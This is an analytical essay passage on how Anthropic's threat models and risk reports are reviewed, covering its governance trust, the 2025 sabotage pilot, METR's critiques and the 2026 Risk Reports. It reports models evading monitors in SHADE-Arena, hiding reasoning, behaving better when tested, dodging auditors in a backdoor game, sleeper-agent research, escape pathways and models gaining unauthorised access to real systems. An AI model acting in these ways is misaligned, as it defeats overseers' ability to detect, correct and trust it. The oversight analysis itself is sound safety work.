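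As at OpenAI, the procedure is better suited to handling broken rules than mistaken threat models, and the lapses Anthropic has admitted are procedural. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, replaced some specified tests of autonomy, left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and run one set of tests that wasn't designed to leave the required safety margin. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but in three of the four cases, part of the remedy was to change the rule. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Each change may have been right, but someone independent should check when a company rewrites a rule it has broken.

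### How independent is the trust?

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust whose five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and are insulated from financial interest in the company. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect one of five directors at first and three later.

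When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to describe these arrangements to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the LTBT is "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The directors the LTBT elects "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. The LTBT's shares pay nothing, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees are therefore much more financially independent than the RSO.

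Their control of the board is less secure, because "authorized members" means seats, including empty ones. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven seats in early October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so if a Risk Report had needed the board's approval that week, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on his own decision. The separate requirement for the LTBT's approval would have been the only real check.

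The seven co-founders also hold, through a joint company, 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, but they can't use those votes to elect the trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the LTBT, which he regards as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. As loops notes, the agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check all the conditions under which others could change or dissolve it.

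New shareholders could make it harder for Anthropic to be cautious. The company went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is good evidence that the offering hasn't made the chief executive unwilling to stop, but it doesn't show whether the trust could stop him if he wanted to continue.

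Since April 2026, the LTBT's trustees have been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, or of a single section, and reject reviewers they don't trust. This may be their most useful power for reviewing threat models, because trustees with broad backgrounds are unlikely to spot a missing step in a biological pathway, and they depend on the company for their briefings. If the internal feedback included the microbiologist's complaint about trained biologists, the trustees could send that question to an outside specialist.

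It could also use this power when the rules are ambiguous. Anthropic must get an external review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

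Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's overall progress and the other about a single model. Read literally, though, together they could mean that Anthropic has crossed its most serious threshold without having a single "highly capable" model, so no external review is compulsory. The policy also describes the threshold as reflecting the definition of such models, which supports the opposite reading. The RSO would normally decide which reading applies, but the LTBT can ask for the review without waiting for that decision.

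## Anthropic's published internal critique of its sabotage threat model, 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic released a risk report on Claude Opus 4 together with a critique by its internal red team, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR, an outside organization, also reviewed the report, which allows a rare comparison of internal and external reviews.

Both groups of reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But Anthropic had been wrong about part of its training process, and it discovered this only because METR kept asking. The report was a practice exercise, so no release depended on the outcome.

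### What counts as sabotage

Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A misaligned model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. The attacker in this threat model is therefore the AI system itself, and misuse by people is out of scope. For example, a model that secretly falsified a safety experiment would cause no immediate harm, but it could lead the company to trust a dangerous successor.

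Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to practise making the kind of full argument that Anthropic's policy would require for future models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Opus 4 hadn't crossed that threshold. They called the result a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't claiming to have met any fixed standard of safety.

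The argument begins with three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, although it may still misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

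Some of the best evidence for the second claim came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one, and another model watches for anything suspicious. When Opus 4 could make private notes, it completed the harmful task undetected 26% of the time, compared with 16% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the monitor could read the reasoning that the models write before acting, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time and Opus 4 never did; Opus 4 kept mentioning the secret task in its reasoning.

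### The nine pathways

Anthropic then described nine pathways and rated the protection against each. The main ratings were as follows.

| What the model might do | Misbehaviour required | Reassurance from its apparent goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a lot of safety research slightly badly | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
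| Plant flaws in code for later models to exploit | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poison the training data of later models | Moderately frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leak Anthropic's confidential information | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copy itself to an outside server and keep running | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Run an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
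| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distort a major government's decisions | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

How often a model has to misbehave matters because each attempt is another chance to get caught. If monitoring catches one attempt in five, a model that has to misbehave 20 times has about a 1% chance of escaping notice, while one that has to misbehave only once has an 80% chance.

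Anthropic found leaks the hardest pathway to rule out because a single leak could do the damage and would take little skill. It also considered leaks the pathway furthest from a catastrophe. Anthropic included them because it assumes that its own success makes AI safer on balance, so anything that weakens the company adds to the danger. A competitor or a regulator might well reject that assumption, but Anthropic's employees are much less likely to, since many of them presumably joined because they believe it.

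Anthropic chose nine pathways that it considered representative, without claiming that the list was complete. It reasoned that evidence strong enough to rule out these nine would also rule out most of the others. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the nine represent the rest, as well as whether each one is as difficult as Anthropic says.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because it didn't think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. Without a number, agreement among reviewers is less informative than it sounds, because one reviewer who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another who puts it at 1 in 100,000 could both accept the phrase.

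### Anthropic's red cell

Evan Hubinger started the Alignment Stress-Testing Team in January 2024, with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid as its first members. In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024), he wrote that Anthropic had given the team a mandate to "red-team Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations" and show how the company's strategies could fail. Other staff would run the required evaluations, and Hubinger's team would ask whether those evaluations and the company's commitments were good enough.

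By October 2024 the team also had a formal role. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, said that the team carried out the internal review required by Anthropic's policy, and that this review informed decisions by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The team looked for flaws in the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards.

Hubinger called this a "second line of defense", the first being the people who run the tests and build the safeguards. Internal auditors would be the third line, so he wasn't claiming that the team was as independent as auditors are. He also didn't say whom the team reported to. If its manager is responsible for the work it criticises, the team needs another way to reach the company's leadership, and Hubinger's account suggests that the formal review provided one.

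The team also does research, which is unusual for a group of reviewers. It trains AI models to misbehave, called "model organisms", so that it can study the misbehaviour. In its "sleeper agents" work, it trained models to write vulnerable code when their prompt indicated that it was the following year, and found that safety training didn't remove the behaviour. This experience should help the team notice when a safety argument assumes that models can't deceive.

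### What the internal reviewers did

Hubinger and his colleague Daniel Ziegler wrote the team's review of the pilot report. Like Anthropic's other technical staff, they could read every passage that the company withheld from the public. They also had evidence that wasn't in the report. Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team checked the facts and analyzed many of the results itself. The team disagreed with some of the report's framings but accepted the conclusion.

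Bowman and colleagues add that the internal and external reviewers both endorsed the level of risk, doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements. This summary comes from the people under review, so it is weak evidence of how serious the doubts were. Ziegler and Hubinger's own text, which Anthropic links from the report's web page, is a better source for their objections. Anthropic also asked the team to comment on whether the redactions to the main report were appropriate.

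The report largely agrees with the reviews but does not "endorse every concern". According to the report, more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but Anthropic chose to publish rather than wait for a consensus. That was the right choice for outside readers, because a negotiated text hides who gave way and on what.

Anthropic's report would have been better still if it had listed the concerns Anthropic rejected and explained why, as OpenAI did for the urgent recommendations it refused on gpt-oss. Readers have to compare the report with the reviews to work out which arguments Anthropic didn't accept.

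### What METR objected to

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. Its staff read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and they could ask Anthropic's employees questions. The final version of the review raises three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR called an issue significant if it made a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the overall conclusion.

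The most important objection was to the second claim, that Opus 4 can't hide what it is doing. Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives would have to work out how to conceal them without writing down any of its reasoning, and thought this very unlikely. METR replied that concealment might not require a plan. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may leave them out from habit.

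METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested and then behave better. Anthropic had found clear written signs of such awareness in about 5% of one set of test conversations, with little change in behaviour. But that figure excludes any cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

One of Anthropic's results gives this objection some support. In a simple game of 5,000 rounds, a model had to choose "backdoor" at least once, but never in a round that an auditor was checking. It couldn't write out any reasoning, and its main clue was that the audited rounds contained messages that looked like tests. Opus 4 won 75.3% of the time, compared with 6.3% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called the improvement concerning but noted that the test messages were easy to identify.

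The third significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be so difficult. METR noted that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and that existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were no precautions.

METR raised a minor issue that Anthropic paid too little attention to how an AI system could influence the direction of research. Anthropic had estimated that a model doing deliberately poor work would be unlikely to more than triple the time a particular experiment took. But a model that persuaded a team to run the wrong experiment could waste all the time spent on it, even if the team finished quickly.

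METR also thought one of the supports for the third claim was weak. Anthropic had been reassured by two exercises in which auditors discovered what was wrong with a model organism. METR found their success unsurprising, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The exercises showed little about whether the same auditors would notice rarer and more sophisticated behaviour.

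In an earlier version of its review, METR raised 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version has 12 issues, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed. Anthropic may not have fixed all of those, since METR may have dropped some after hearing Anthropic's explanation. METR says that the published report addresses many of the issues it had raised.

It also endorsed the redactions, which were fairly small and marked where they occurred. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR said two of the redactions affected its own assessment. Those two concerned how much Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 3.7 and how much the later Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report describes what kind of information Anthropic withheld in them.

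### The mistake about training

Early in its review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements that it wanted to rely on. One was that training had never directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Anthropic initially indicated that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic attributed its initial answer to "internal miscommunications" that became clear "only in response to questions from METR".

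The error mattered because Anthropic was treating innocent-looking reasoning as evidence of innocent intentions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has bad intentions. If it would reveal them in its reasoning 90% of the time, finding no sign of them reduces that chance to about 0.1%. If training has lowered that rate to 30%, finding no sign of them reduces the chance only to about 0.7%.

Bowman says the internal reviewers had access to the same information and had drafted their review by around the time METR began. Anthropic hasn't explained who believed what, so it isn't clear why nobody inside the company had corrected the error. A plausible explanation is that close colleagues rarely ask each other to confirm in writing what they all think they know, whereas METR had to ask because it couldn't take anything for granted.

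If that is right, the blind spot had little to do with expertise, and Anthropic could reduce it without outsiders. Its red cell could list every fact that a risk report depends on and ask the person who did the work to confirm each one. Members of the red cell might still find it awkward to question a colleague's answer and demand the evidence, which METR could do routinely.

METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. This process could have missed a false belief that everyone at Anthropic sincerely shared.

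One error doesn't show that METR was the better reviewer overall. METR read a draft of the internal review near the start, so the two reviews weren't independent, and some of METR's points may have built on the internal reviewers' work. If the two groups had worked separately and compared findings afterwards, the overlap would have given a rough estimate of how many problems both had missed.

Suppose insiders list 20 problems, outsiders list 23, and 10 problems are on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the problems the insiders listed. If they have also found half of all the problems, there are 46 in total, of which 13 are on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because the two groups are likely to overlook some of the same things.

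### What changed in the threat model

Bowman and colleagues say that the drafting and the reviews led them to "substantially revise" their threat models. They don't list the revisions, but the published accounts show some of them.

The structure of the argument changed the most. Bowman had expected to make three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wasn't inclined to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough by itself. Without monitoring, current models could already do some "quite scary things". Researchers couldn't rule out that a normally well-behaved model would occasionally act badly in an unusual situation. Neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the monitoring infrastructure it would need.

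The authors replaced this plan with a few dozen smaller claims and the nine pathways, which they kept refining until they were reasonably confident that ruling them out would rule out sabotage more broadly. Bowman attributes much of the change in focus to working with real models and security systems rather than hypothetical ones. The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people about who would notice strange behaviour and what they would do about it. It uncovered a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that was relevant to two or three of the pathways.

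The new argument is more realistic, but its parts depend on each other. Anthropic trusts both its monitoring and its tests of the model's goals partly because it thinks Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning. METR's objection to that claim therefore also weakens the case for monitoring and the claim about the model's goals. Anthropic accepts that substantially weakening any one part of the argument could substantially increase the risk.

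METR's questions about training had the most visible effect. Anthropic revised the relevant sections and moved away from that kind of training pressure on reasoning in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It says that working with METR "helped accelerate" some of these changes. Anthropic credits the broader revisions to the drafting process and both reviews together, so it is hard to tell how much its own red cell contributed.

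### A review with little at stake

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, sent the draft report for review on 20 August and published the report on 28 October. By then it had also released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report didn't cover, partly because they were more likely to recognise tests. The review came too late to affect the launch of Opus 4, and Anthropic states that the report was "not currently load-bearing" under its policy. Publishing a disagreement is much easier in these circumstances than a week before an important launch.

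Anthropic meant its edits after August to clarify the existing situation and didn't focus on adding safeguards. It listed possible improvements in an appendix. For example, it estimated that a monitor covering most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if it could also stop the model.

The Stress-Testing Team had already reviewed the evidence on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. That question had more at stake, because a yes would have obliged Anthropic to give the public more, including the kind of argument it was only practising in the pilot. Anthropic published the team's critique of the pilot. It gave METR the team's report on the threshold evidence but left that report out of the publication, so readers could not see the team's critique of the decision that had made the pilot optional.

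### The Opus 4.6 review

In November 2025 Bowman said that Anthropic had just committed to writing similar reports for every future model that advanced the frontier. It published one on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic again showed the redacted passages to the Stress-Testing Team and planned to ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests, which would make Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour less reliable. METR also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

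METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for judging a model after its release, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release the model.

Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews, and recommended the February review because it assessed the report as METR had first received it. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded to criticism. They couldn't do this in 2025, when METR published only its final list of issues.

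The Stress-Testing Team also reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, and METR (2026) received a draft of that review. It isn't clear whether Anthropic published the final version. Outsiders can see how METR's concern about models recognizing tests changed, from a significant issue in 2025 to its main disagreement in 2026. They would need the Stress-Testing Team's later reviews, as well as its first, to trace its objections over time.

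## Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports: what passed internal review and what was later corrected

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to approve each report and any plans that depend on it. By contrast, no decision depended on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage exercise.

The February report passed internal review with at least two serious problems. METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running for about 50,000 contractors, and it revised one of the February ratings. A gap in the threat model contributed to both problems.

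### Four threats and four ratings

In February, Anthropic assessed the whole company, including models that only its staff used. It judged both the danger its own models added and the danger the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

| Threat model | What could happen | Rating in February |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
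| Automated research | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power or, if they have dangerous goals, cause a catastrophe | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Moderately resourced groups create something far more damaging than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

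Anthropic used these ratings to conclude that continuing to develop and release models passed "a societal cost-benefit test", so a mistaken rating could have affected its decision to continue.

### The survey of 16 employees

The rating for automated research depended on whether Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, could do all the work needed to advance an important field. Anthropic used AI research as its test case. Opus 4.6 already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show whether it had reached that level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

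The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and some details of how it had followed up on the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey a weak basis for a rating of "very low". The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, though only the second view would support the rating.

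Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up on only the worrying answers, any corrections would make the model look less capable.

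One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and effectively counted the response as a no. METR said it would have been more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one had not answered.

The wording may also have influenced respondents, because the survey asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which told them what their employer thought. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option below 1% or a space to write in any percentage.

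### Fast progress without full automation

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, so a better survey would not have fixed it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6's inability to fully automate AI research was enough to consider the risk low. METR replied that AI could dramatically accelerate research long before it automated everything. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the overall direction.

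In a hypothetical example, if choosing a direction takes a fifth of a team's time and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the work takes 28% as long as before. Research then moves about 3.6 times as fast, even though AI still can't replace the people in charge.

This is a gap in the threat model, because Anthropic had named very fast progress as the danger but assumed it would require full automation. Even if every employee had answered the survey correctly, Anthropic would still have missed a model that tripled the pace of research without fully automating it. The hypothetical developer that tested only novices made the same kind of mistake.

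The mistake is surprising because Anthropic's new policy, released the same month, already treated speed as a warning sign. The policy's original wording, quoted in Anthropic's log of policy changes, refers to AI compressing two years of progress "into a single year". A reviewer could have found the gap by comparing the report with the policy. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report but doesn't appear to have published that review. It may have contained this objection, in which case the approvers overruled or overlooked it.

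METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It was convinced by later evidence, including its own tests and the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. In February, Anthropic's approvers didn't yet have those months of experience, though they had some evidence that the report left out, such as examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence helpful but not sufficient.

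### What Anthropic changed

METR finished two versions of its review on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, explaining that one employee hadn't directly answered the question and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Neither correction addressed METR's objection about acceleration, so METR kept it in both versions. METR published both reviews in May and recommended the original version.

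Anthropic dealt with acceleration more fully in August. By then it was tracking how quickly its models improved, and it defined the threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It estimated that AI was making its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This largely addresses the gap METR found. METR's finding may not be the only reason for the change, since the policy already suggested this approach and Anthropic had clarified the definition in April after readers questioned it.

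Between the two reports, Anthropic also corrected a claim about its safeguards. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April. Three days later the company revised it to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, rather than all of it. The difference matters to anyone relying on the monitor, and an internal reviewer could have caught the error by asking the red-teamers what they had tested.

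### How the August argument works

The August report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic combined the two weapons threats into one and renamed sabotage "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It also analysed Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than its flagship Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

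The misalignment section is much more formal than its predecessor. Anthropic distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which appears in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears in so few that tests could miss it. For each kind, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards. Multiplying the three gives the risk. For example, a 2% chance of a hidden problem, a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, and safeguards that fail 30% of the time would give a risk of 0.06%.

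Anthropic supports this calculation with eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
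6. They are only somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low.

The first claim means that models probably can't get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model may recognise as tests. METR raised the same objection to the 2025 pilot.

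Another problem from the pilot recurred. METR's questions during the pilot had revealed that training might have discouraged a model from writing down bad intentions. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its training systems had again exposed models' private reasoning to the process that rewards them. This affected an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously thought almost all such leaks were gone, but later found more.

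### Does ruling out eight pathways rule out the rest?

The seventh claim matters most for reviewing threat models, because in it Anthropic vouches for its own list of pathways. The list keeps eight of the nine from the 2025 pilot: two kinds of sabotage of safety research, flaws planted in code, poisoned training data, escape to outside computers, unmonitored copies inside Anthropic, and interference with other AI developers or governments. Leaks of confidential information no longer have their own entry. That may be reasonable, since Anthropic had considered them the furthest from a catastrophe.

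Anthropic supports the claim by arguing that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the pathways it lists are the main ones it can find, and that it has good reasons to think each is unlikely or preventable. Its monitoring strengthens this argument, because the monitors look for deception and attempts to avoid oversight in general. A pathway nobody has listed might still require a model to plan, make several attempts and hide what it was doing, so the monitors might catch it.

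The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) rejects the claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He finds the list useful but says that ruling out these eight pathways doesn't rule out everything else. His best point is that the list would be good evidence only if it were a "held out test set", the machine learning term for examples a system hasn't seen during training. If Anthropic had built its safeguards first and then found that they blocked eight pathways it hadn't considered, that would suggest they could block a ninth. But Anthropic had these eight in mind while working out its safeguards, so success against them is little evidence that the safeguards would block a pathway it hadn't considered.

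The unlisted pathways could account for most of the danger even if they are rare. Suppose one attempt in ten uses an unlisted pathway, and safeguards stop 95% of attempts on listed pathways but only half of the others. Then 4.5% of all attempts succeed through listed pathways and 5% succeed through unlisted ones.

Recent incidents support his objection. In evaluations built by one of Anthropic's partners, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. None of the eight pathways covers a model attacking real systems because it thinks they are part of a test. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, so the incidents don't disprove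 Anthropic's claim, but they show how an unlisted pathway can go unnoticed.

Anthropic also took a long time to find the incidents. It disclosed three of them on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. This incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so the approvers of the February report had assessed that model without knowing about it. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

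thezvi also criticises what Anthropic counts as misalignment. In February, the sabotage threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version excludes them. He argues that much of the damage in OpenAI's July escape was incidental, caused by agents pursuing other goals. On this point the earlier threat model seems better, since an accident can corrupt safety research as badly as a plot can.

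### What "low" means

Anthropic raised the misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". That is hard to reconcile with the eighth claim. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low rather than very low, the total risk can't be very low, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi noticed this, and an internal reviewer could have too. Anthropic may have used the words loosely, but then the change of rating is also hard to interpret.

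The numbers it gave for new biological weapons are easier to check. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Its overall estimates ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits those figures if there are about ten such groups. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. Doubling all three would raise the top estimate from 2% to 16%. Even if he is wrong, reviewers can argue more productively about a specific number than about a word like "low".

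He also objects to Anthropic's assumption that AI wouldn't much help well-resourced groups make known weapons, since they could already make them. He thinks making an attack much easier still matters. This is the same problem as with the trained biologist, and it remained in both reports.

### A shorter review before staff use a model

Anthropic's employees use new models before the public does, and only employees can use Model 2. A review held just before public release would come too late for models employees were already using, and would never happen for Model 2. In August, Anthropic described a separate review before internal deployment.

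thezvi reports that this review has a "much shorter duration", which Anthropic attributes to practical necessity, and that it consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the test results come from earlier versions of the model, saved during training. For Model 2, Anthropic began with a limited deployment in places with better controls.

Starting small is sensible because Anthropic can learn from real use while it still has a good chance of containing a problem. But thezvi suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, and Anthropic's threat model supports him. Six of the eight pathways run through the company's systems, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use. Yet it gives widespread internal use, the more dangerous step, the shorter review. If a full review would take too long,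 Anthropic could keep a new model in the restricted setting until the review was finished.

### Claude reviews the assessment of Claude

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section for anything misrepresented, omitted or redacted unnecessarily. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model could search internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes.

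Claude disclosed its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic had relied on a system for keeping certain data out of training, but it had failed repeatedly. Some evaluations had also leaked into the training data. Claude also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

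Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it didn't delay the report to do so.

An AI reviewer is more independent than employees in some ways. Claude has no shares, promotion prospects or friends in the department, and it can read far more in 24 minutes than a person could. But Anthropic trained it, chose what to show it, and decided whether to publish its review. A bigger problem is that the reviewer, Mythos 5, was also one of the two models being assessed. If it were secretly misaligned, it would have a reason to write a reassuring review, so its approval is least reliable in the case the review needs to detect.

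Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned in this way. A trustworthy model might approve the section 80% of the time, and a misaligned one 95% of the time. Approval would then raise the chance of misalignment to about 1.2%. Claude's criticisms don't have this problem, because staff can confirm that the filters failed.

Claude may also have blind spots as a reviewer. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and none mentioned the simple ways to disable it that Anthropic already knew about. This is reassuring about the models as potential attackers, but it also suggests they could miss serious problems when reviewing the system. A METR employee who tested the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as the known ones. Older Claude models run the monitoring, so a flaw shared by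 Claude models could affect both the monitoring and the review.

Human outsiders had much less access than Claude. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. As of August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review of the report. thezvi wants the Trust to request one next time "at minimum".

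### Eleven months without filters

The most serious correction concerned biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers on its most capable models, which are automated filters that block conversations that could help someone build such a weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers for use in training.

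About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker in its threat models. It thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

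The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached the people and systems that look for misuse. Anthropic could reconstruct what happened only from the original transcripts.

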